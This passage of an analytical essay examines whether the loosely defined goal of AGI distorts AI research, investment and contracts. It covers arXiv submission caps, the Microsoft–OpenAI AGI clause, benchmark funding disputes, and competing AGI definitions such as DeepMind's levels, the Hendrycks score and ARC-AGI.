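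The same growth appears on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The figures up to September 2026 come from arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), and the last figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
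| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the cap | 42,152 |

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris explains that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers. arXiv described the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Its staff and volunteer moderators had dealt with almost 9,000 support requests arising from September's submissions alone. 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site QbitAI that they were also seeing more "thin" papers and more "salami" papers, which split one piece of research into several.

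Submissions still rose by 4.4% in October. Doubling in two years is a little under 3% a month, so there was no sign of a slowdown, though one month is too short to judge the policy. The cap is also easy to get round because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) noted. Avasthi (2026), in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, objects to the whole idea. She complains that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, when it ought to depend on how much science people are doing.

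In terms of Smaldino and McElreath's model, a cap on papers removes one advantage of careless work but leaves the other. With a limit of two, a careless lab can no longer post ten papers while a careful one posts two, but it can still reach the limit more easily because more of its experiments come out positive.

Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026, while other categories roughly doubled overall. The faster growth in AI may be partly due to the appeal of a grand goal, but money, jobs and AI researchers' unusual comfort with AI tools may also have contributed. Loose AI goals can't explain why mathematicians and physicists are posting more papers too.

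### Where a grand goal could make a difference

The labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model have no grand goal, yet their methods still get worse, so career pressure alone can be enough to degrade science, at least in theory. A loose goal might add to the problem by making claims harder to refute. Another lab can check whether a program solves 90% of a set of maths problems, but no replication can refute the claim that the program is a step towards general reasoning. If an author makes the grand claim in the abstract and the modest one in the results, a failed replication refutes only the modest one.

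This harm may have a limit, however. In the model, effort fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications and failed replications were ruinous. Shielding authors from replication would therefore speed the decline but couldn't make the end result much worse. It would matter more in a field where replication works better than it does in the simulation, and AI may be such a field because checking results takes few resources.

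A loose goal also seems to have helped scores become so important. Lotfi and colleagues describe AI's founding question, whether machines can exhibit intelligent behaviour, as "deliberately vague". Researchers could avoid arguing about intelligence by measuring performance on tasks with clear answers. The loose goal therefore led to stricter tests of narrower abilities, almost the opposite of what the critics fear. Lotfi and colleagues worry more about goals such as making AI safe or interpretable, because people disagree about what counts as success. They fear that researchers used to scores will adopt the first convenient measure before anyone has checked that it measures the right thing.

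The grand goal shows most clearly in how people describe their benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found that the makers of many prominent benchmarks play down construct validity and present results as progress towards AGI. They claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly, but their benchmarks mostly test science and mathematics. The study concludes that these benchmarks serve marketing more than science. This is good evidence that people use AGI to make a narrow test sound important, but it doesn't show that reviewers are impressed.

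An experiment could test whether reviewers reward loosely defined goals. Conference organisers could give reviewers the same paper with different abstracts. One would say that a program solves more puzzles than its rivals, another would call it a step towards general reasoning, and a third would boast without mentioning any loose goal. Boasts of this third kind have become more common in medical research. Between 1974 and 2014, the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 2,500% more common in the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, according to research that Smaldino and McElreath cite. If reviewers liked "a groundbreaking puzzle solver" as much as "a step towards general reasoning", they would be rewarding the boast, and a clearer definition of reasoning wouldn't change that.

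## Money that follows the promise

Investors, like reviewers, have to judge work before they know how it will turn out. A vague promise can be worth more to investors than a precise one, even though a clear goal would let them stop paying a company that missed it.

### Why investors might prefer a vague promise

Suppose one company promises software that reads X-rays, and has a 10% chance of making a profit from it. Another company promises general AI, and might make a profit from X-rays, translation, programming, tutoring or customer service, with an independent 10% chance in each market. Its chance of succeeding in at least one of them is about 41%:

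1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

This advantage comes from the breadth of the goal, since the company would have the same 41% chance if it named the five markets and set itself a test in each. A loose goal also lets the company fail in all five markets, have a surprise success with wedding speeches, and still call this progress towards general AI. Start-ups usually raise money in several rounds, and early investors gain on paper when later ones pay more for shares. A failed test just before a new round could cost the early investors a lot, so they have some reason to like a goal that sets no test.

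Loosely defined goals are also less of a problem for shareholders than for scientists, because shareholders can make a lot of money without finding out whether the system is intelligent, which is what scientists want to know.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, bases a theory of hype on the difference between vague and precise promises. Ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon discover whether the product works. "Deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at some undefined future time, so nobody can check it now. People don't know what AGI would be, what it would be used for, when it would arrive or how it would make money, and each of these uncertainties leaves room for an optimistic story. Investment makes these stories more believable, which attracts more investment. A narrowly defined technology such as insulin recovers less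 easily from failure. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the vagueness of AGI may damage research but benefits companies and investors.

Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that shifting AGI forecasts often reflect funding cycles. The evidence is a selection of public statements and documents, including forecasts by three people. In 2011, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it could come as early as 2026 or much later. In 2025, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said it would begin to happen in 2030. But different people can disagree about the future without trying to raise money. Better evidence would be that the same person's forecasts became more optimistic before funding rounds and less so afterwards.

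The paper also points to the size of the investments, such as the round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in April 2025. But OpenAI already had ChatGPT, one of the most popular products in the world, and investors may have been paying mainly for that. Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that ChatGPT's success made the grander vision more convincing. To separate the effect of the promise from that of the product, we would need to compare companies with similar products but different promises. The theory plausibly explains why loose goals might attract money, but it doesn't show how much.

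### Putting AGI in a contract

A vague goal is more of a problem when a payment depends on it. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their partnership came to include a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

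OpenAI's charter defined AGI by whether it could outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves a lot of room for legal dispute. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks, for example, whether anyone could measure this before companies were using the system, or if the law slowed its use. OpenAI also had the sole right to decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model.

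In 2023, the companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI. It required systems with the "ability to generate" about $100 billion in profits, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* adds that the systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Both accounts come from reporting by The Information, a technology news site that had seen documents OpenAI gave to investors.

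This definition would have protected Microsoft for a long time, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. But it was less precise than it looks, because a system can have the ability to generate profits it hasn't generated yet, so somebody would have had to judge a forecast. The reported wording also has no time limit, so a system that could earn $1 billion a year would qualify if it could keep going for a century.

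In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not include the experts' names or the standard they would apply. A panel can settle a dispute without a good definition, much as a jury can decide whether somebody behaved reasonably, but the decision may then depend heavily on who is on the panel.

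A lot of money still depended on the expert panel's decision. OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters, and these payments would essentially end once the panel verified AGI. The decision would have determined which company kept about $2 billion of every $10 billion OpenAI earned. The companies lowered the stakes in other ways by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if AGI came first.

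OpenAI and Microsoft went further in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive.

| Terms | Who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI | What depended on the decision |
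|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods before 2030, and OpenAI's payments |
| April 2026 | The announcement mentions nobody | Nothing in the announced terms |

Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) agree. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, because the companies have not explained why they changed the terms or whether the panel still has a role. They may have had other reasons, such as letting OpenAI sell its products through other cloud providers. But over a few years the companies replaced OpenAI's own judgement with a sum of money, then a panel, then fixed dates. The loosely defined term was evidently hard to work with once billions of dollars depended on it.

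It also let OpenAI talk about AGI more freely. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed the company had reached AGI, his remark did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft under the published terms.

Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. After a storm in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their bond covered. The industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. A storm may still flatten a city without producing enough wind at the right weather station, but the insurer accepts this risk to know when it will be paid. Buyers of experimental drugs also use an observable trigger when they promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

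AGI may still be a condition in at least one contract, Amazon's investment in OpenAI. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or sold shares to the public. According to GeekWire, Amazon's later filings confirm that a public offering can force it to invest the rest. They also mention a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon would have five business days to buy its remaining shares, but the definition of that event is blacked out, so we don't know whether it refers to AGI. If it does, the two companies presumably have a definition of AGI that they can apply within a week but that Amazon's shareholders can't read.

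### From patient money to yearly scores

Governments can fund vague goals too. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 natural language processing researchers. Senior researchers remembered a time when DARPA provided "patient money", which came without a list of required results. They gave small demonstrations, and one recalled the measure of success as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before."

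That sounds like it would encourage the kind of work John Pierce complained about in 1969, when he said glamour attracted money given without thought. But the researchers also remembered a small community where everybody knew each other, and people who know each other's work can spot a misleading demonstration without a formal test. Relying on that familiarity became impossible as the field grew. The number of people publishing at the main computational linguistics venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022.

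One interviewee credited the change in funding to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. The interviewee said that DARPA had previously paid for crazy ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but under Tether the attitude every year was "show me the metrics". Other interviewees credited earlier officials, including Charles Wayne, who had brought shared tests to DARPA's speech research in the 1980s. Open-ended funding can't have been universal even before the 1980s, because DARPA set its speech researchers a definite task in 1971. The interviews are better evidence of how researchers experienced the change than of exactly when it happened.

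The new funding encouraged work that could show steadily rising scores. Researchers competed to get better results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically labelled sentences released in 1993. One interviewee said that comparing methods on benchmarks "really brought people together to exchange ideas". Others thought these comparisons had helped the field abandon elegant methods that performed badly.

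It also shut out ideas that needed longer to work. Some interviewees regretted that researchers couldn't get money for methods that did poorly in early evaluations. The study's main example is neural networks, which were out of favour until about 2011 and later became the basis of almost all modern AI. But we remember neural networks because they succeeded, and funders who were willing to wait presumably also paid for many ideas that never led to anything.

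A funder who demands a better score every year will detect failure more easily, but may also reject a good idea in its first year. For exploratory research, a loose goal and sceptical colleagues may therefore be better than a precise test applied too early. This argument doesn't apply to a company that presents its exploratory results to investors as proof of progress.

### Who pays for the test

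A company can also use a precise test to support a vague promise. In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of difficult, unpublished maths problems, and reported that the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The jump was impressive, but most people who read about it didn't know OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

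Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper, posted the day OpenAI announced o3. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this support. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

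Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. This is a useful control because a model that had learned the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. OpenAI's earlier test probably used more computing power, a different set of problems and a different version of the model, so the lower score doesn't show that anyone cheated. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

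FrontierMath's problems have definite answers that a computer can check, so a vague goal can't explain what went wrong. A customer had paid for a test of its own product, and readers didn't know. Companies also pay their auditors, but everybody knows this and can allow for it. Meta's use of a customised Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard was similar, because readers again needed information about the score that wasn't in the headline.

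### Whether buyers believe the scores

Advertised scores would do less harm if customers ignored them. In *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy.

All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they treated a good score very differently. One researcher said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark "won't get published". A software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark. A bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good one was to get it accepted. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health.

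Many of the product and policy workers therefore wrote their own tests or had people try the model. A researcher in medical AI had found that multiple-choice questions poorly predicted how a model would do in a clinic. People working on speech recognition, who use the word error rate, were happier with their benchmarks. This fits the critics' view that tests work better when the goal is clear. It also suggests that ordinary buyers can test a model even when the field's goal is loose, since a clinic can check whether the model writes good discharge letters without first defining intelligence.

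The interviews support the reply that firms measure real work, but the sample is small and unusually well informed, since several participants built benchmarks themselves. A hospital manager with no technical staff might trust an advertised score much more. Only one of the 19 participants was a venture capitalist, so the study can't show what investors do.

By 2026, Epoch and the Center for AI Safety were also testing models on real office and freelance work. Their tests show that buyers could measure useful work the same way, but because both are research organisations, the tests are weaker evidence that most buyers do.

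### What regulators can punish

US regulators do act against false claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser that had told clients its AI used their data to predict which companies were "about to make it big". The commission found that Delphia had no such capability, and the firm paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

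In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, brought a case closer to the critics' complaint about narrow results. A company called Workado had advertised a program that it said could tell with 98% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the commission, the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing, and an independent test on more general writing found it 53% accurate, about as good as tossing a coin. The commission ordered Workado to stop making such claims without reliable evidence.

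Both companies had made claims that somebody could check. Punishing a company for saying it is on the path to AGI would be much harder. US courts often dismiss fraud claims over puffery, boasts so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them. The law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings. Auditors can check whether a company earned the revenue it reports, but they don't normally certify that its software understands language. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer "a step towards general intelligence" to "98% accurate", even though the second claim is more useful to customers.

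A drug company that promises to "transform medicine" gets much the same protection as a company that promises AGI. But a loose goal doesn't protect everything a company says while pursuing it. If OpenAI invented a benchmark score, it couldn't use the vagueness of its mission as a defence.

The spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a court can avoid the question even when AGI is part of the promise. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The Information reported that the judge told the jury it wasn't a technical case and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit company and had sued too late, and the jury sided with them after less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Whether someone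 met a deadline for filing a lawsuit is much easier to check than whether a company has kept a promise about AGI.

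## Can the grand goal be defined precisely?

If everyone agreed on a test for AGI, a court could judge whether a company had kept its promise, and a reviewer could judge whether a paper had brought the goal closer. Several groups have tried to create one. A good definition should state in advance what counts as failure, be hard to satisfy just by practising for the test, and commit people to accepting the result if a system passes.

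### Levels instead of a finishing line

Google DeepMind made the best-known attempt to define AGI precisely. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and found that some covered how many kinds of task a system could do but not how well it did them. They put breadth and performance on separate axes and proposed a series of levels, like the ones engineers use for self-driving cars.

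| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None in 2023 |
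| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None in 2023 |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English essays are compared only with those of people fluent in English. A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks, so they were rated "Emerging AGI".

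The grid is less precise than it looks, because Morris and colleagues didn't say which tasks count, how many a system must pass, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. They wrote that testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't, so a single failure would disqualify it. But they also expected the pass mark, which they declined to name, to be very high but probably below 100%, which would allow a system to fail a task and still qualify.

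Even the examples in "Levels of AGI" are hard to place on its scale. The paper rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But most people can't draw, and the Expert level requires doing better than 90% of those who can.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposed five levels of generality to go with the levels of performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as all or nothing. A finer scale would help describe a system that can do half of what people do, but somebody would still have to choose the tasks.

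Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, but they left others to build it. Developers can't train for this test because it doesn't exist.

In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team, including some of the same people, proposed a way to do the measuring. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, attention, memory and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty and have an independent body check the results. They would also give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what share of people the system beats on each faculty.

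This makes failure much clearer, since a system that lags behind people on even one faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. Success is less clear, because Burnell and colleagues would want "further scrutiny" even of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They also printed profiles only of imaginary systems, because the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and other faculties had large gaps.

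The comparison group had also changed, from skilled adults to adults with a secondary education. On a task such as reading financial accounts, the median for skilled adults is surely much higher. A system could therefore reach the human median under the company's later framework but not under its earlier one.

### A score out of 100

Thirty-three researchers, including Hendrycks and Song, scored real AI systems in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), using a well-educated adult as their standard for AGI. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores tend to correlate in people.

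The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points and divided into narrower ones. General knowledge, for example, gives 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A total of 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
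| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to give priority to breadth, but it's hard to believe that speed matters exactly as much as reasoning. Other weights give quite different totals. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%. If storing memories counted triple, it would score 48%.

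The weights matter less than these figures suggest. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. A system with full marks on everything would score 100% under any weights, so the choice of weights doesn't affect what counts as AGI. But it does make 57% a poor measure of how far away AGI is. A system could reach 90% without being able to store any new memories.

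Borrowing from human psychology is a bigger problem. Morris and colleagues had warned that tests designed for people may not be valid for computers. Human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what you told her yesterday, so we can learn a lot about her from a short test. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be very unusual in a person. The thirty-three researchers can reply that they test the narrow abilities separately for this reason. If a system fails at something most people find easy, we also learn something about it whichever theory of intelligence is right.

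It's also unclear whether a well-educated adult would score 100%. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. One sample question asks for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and another asks about the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. But many chemists know little about Iranian politics. If a typical well-educated adult would score 85%, a pass mark of 100% is stricter than the definition it's meant to represent.

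Still, under this definition, a system clearly fails if it scores below 100%. It is less clear who should do the marking. The definition lists tasks that anyone can assess by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the answers hard to memorise, but two examiners could give the same system different marks.

Developers can also train for the kinds of task on the list, which isn't necessarily cheating. A model has improved if its developer gives it lasting memory, but it's less clear whether it has improved if the developer gives it a notebook instead. Morris and colleagues care about what a system can do, not how, so the notebook should count. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities and are wary of "compensatory strategies". Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is like concluding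 that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

GPT-5 was so far from a pass in 2025 that nobody had to decide whether to accept one. The thirty-three might not all have done so. One of them is Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies. In September 2026, he called GPT-6 Astra impressive but suspected it would have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). His group's definition consists of well-scoped tasks, so a perfect score might not have removed that doubt.

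### Measuring how fast a system learns

As Fletcher and Khan explain, François Chollet objects that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough data, so he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a person who learns a card game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that needs a million games to play equally well.

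His ARC-AGI tests try to measure this with puzzles that are new to the system and need very little background knowledge.

| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | 20% in 2020 | 55.5% in the 2024 competition |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Harder puzzles of the same kind | 24% in the 2025 competition | 91.25% in the 2026 competition |
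| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Play a game without knowing its rules or its aim | 0.51% at launch | 62.7% in September 2026 in the standard harness, or 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features |

According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version of the test, developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on the first version rose only to about 34%. This is good evidence that the test measured something other than stored knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model then made a breakthrough in December 2024. When ARC Prize (2025) announced a harder test, it described o3's breakthrough as the moment when AI "moved beyond pure memorization".

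In ARC-AGI-3, a system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and must work out everything else. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Because that baseline is a median, nearly half the people who finished a typical level would fall short of it. Hardly anyone would score 100% on the whole test, and a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that a system is 62.7% as good as a person.

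The score also counts only the actions a system takes in the game. It leaves out earlier training, although Chollet's definition is about how efficiently a system learns. It also leaves out the cost, which was about $19,000 for Astra's best run.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in spring 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and OpenAI complained that the official harness lowered its score. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories.

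Zeng and colleagues reported a much higher score that month, 99%, using Claude models without retraining them. Their harness had the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. But they used the public games, which anyone can study. They also ran a second model on any game where the first had scored below 80, and kept the better result.

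ARC Prize keeps other games hidden so that developers can't prepare for each one. Its designers also intend the official leaderboard to discount gains from systems that target the test. But developers can still prepare for the type of test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the two competitions. It scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder didn't train it on the test games, but some of its versions had learned from recordings of earlier attempts at such tasks. He attributes the scores to many complementary choices in design and training. Some of the skill in learning new games therefore came from the engineer, which Chollet's definition was meant to exclude.

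The ARC-AGI series has a fairly clear rule for deciding that a system isn't AGI, but no rule for deciding that it is. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, so a system that fails to do so is not yet AGI. However, ARC Prize had warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

The results still changed some minds. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning the games more efficiently than machines, but reported that Astra had proved this wrong. Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had expected and moved his forecast for AGI to an earlier date, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

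### When it is fair to replace a passed test

If learners start memorising the answers to a driving test, the examiners can fairly write new questions about the same rules of the road, but it would be unfair to add a lap of a racetrack just because too many people are passing.

There was a good case for replacing ARC-AGI-1. Even the tiny Hierarchical Reasoning Model later did fairly well on it, and nobody would call that network generally intelligent. ARC-AGI-1 also involved no exploring, which people do when they learn something new. Adding games in ARC-AGI-3 therefore brought the test closer to Chollet's definition. ARC Prize announced the limits of ARC-AGI-3 before any system had done well on it. If it had discovered them only after Astra's success, they would have looked like an excuse.

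ARC Prize is considering tests of "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation" next, which may be harder to defend. Most people have never invented anything important or redesigned their own brains. A test that most people would fail might be a useful measure of AI, but a system could fail it and still meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires only human skills.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote Chollet as saying that we will have AGI when it becomes impossible to create benchmarks that are easy for humans but impossible for AI. Anyone who thinks a system isn't AGI can support that claim by producing such a benchmark, but nobody can prove that none exists. Researchers could instead agree on how much searching is enough, much as a publisher pays for two rounds of proofreading and then prints the book without proof that it has no misprints.

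AGI researchers could do something similar. They could give an independent group a year and a fixed budget to find tasks that most untrained adults can do and a particular system can't, and agree beforehand to accept the result. Without such a limit, sceptics can always ask for another test, and the claim that a system isn't AGI becomes as hard to refute as the claim that it is a step towards AGI.

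Somebody also has to decide when the limit has been reached. Aguilera Briones argues that we should judge a definition partly by who wrote it, who certifies the results and who may revise it. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced that five leading AI companies were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3 and that an academic panel would audit its testing. The sponsorship was public, but AI companies that help pay for a test of AGI have an interest in its results.

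A pass mark can work well when people agree what it is for, even if they haven't settled what intelligence is. ARC Prize offered a Grand Prize for scoring 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Four teams passed that mark in 2026, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the prize went to Yi-Chia Chen.

### Whether a better definition would be enough

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this alternative at the end of their paper. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoided some of the traps, particularly the illusion that everyone already agrees, and they can't rule out a definition that avoids the rest. They still think researchers should drop the goal, for three reasons.

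People usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, while Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many specific goals. Their objection to having one goal is reasonable, but a precise definition would give them the specificity they want. Burnell and colleagues' framework would even give researchers ten separate things to work on.

Another reason is that technology ought to benefit people, and researchers chasing AGI can forget this. That may be true, but it concerns the purpose of research, not whether its experiments are sound. "Supporting and benefiting human beings" is also a very loose goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply, correctly, that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. But these work by choosing particular people and needs, and researchers can make AGI more specific in the same way.

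Their best reason is that the word itself encourages hype, however carefully anyone defines it. They worry that even a test like ARC becomes another leaderboard for companies to chase, with extra press attention. The events of 2026 support them. Greg Brockman could have used any of the three definitions described here at Astra's launch. Instead, he said it was not unreasonable to believe we were in the AGI era, according to Bauschard (2026) in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*.

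But the definitions did help other people answer him. ARC Prize could more easily defend its cautious verdict on Astra because it had already said what its test couldn't show. A researcher can also use a definition that others reject. For example, people can check the claim that GPT-5 scores 57% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues even if they think it's a bad test.

A definition can therefore make individual claims more precise, but AGI remains a loose goal because the field still has no agreed rule for what counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that the three approaches measure different things. Better evidence about Astra therefore won't make them agree.

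Researchers could use Drew McDermott's renaming test to see how much of the remaining problem comes from the term "AGI". They could show one group of readers GPT-5's results as an "AGI Score" and another group the same results as a "Ten-Ability Score", then ask both groups what GPT-5 can do. If the first group expected much more of it, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would be right that a better definition isn't enough.

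## Is the loose goal the cause?

If loose goals make AI science worse, researchers with clearly defined goals should run better experiments, other things being equal. For a rough comparison, we can sort goals by how many kinds of task they cover and by whether people agree on a rule for success.

| Goal | Clear rule for success | No agreed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Weak work: predicting civil wars, comparing AI with doctors, speeding up fluid simulations. Strong work: predicting protein structures, proving theorems | Weak work: finding "imagination" in an image model |
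| Broad | Fairly strong work: testing AI on freelance projects | Mixed work: testing for language understanding or AGI |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so we can't count them up and compare the totals. But they already cause trouble for the simplest version of the critics' claim, because some of the weakest work and some of the strongest have the same kind of goal. (Proving a famous conjecture is very ambitious, but it's still one kind of task, so it counts as narrow here.)

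### Leaked answers

Data leakage happens when a model gets information in a test that it wouldn't have in real use. Suppose researchers want to predict which patients have high blood pressure, using records that include prescriptions. A model can score very well by checking for blood pressure tablets, but it won't help find undiagnosed patients. Leakage also happens when researchers test a model on its training data, so benchmark contamination is a form of leakage.

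In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. The share of papers affected ranged from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. The list doesn't measure how common leakage is in science as a whole, because it includes only reviews that found it.

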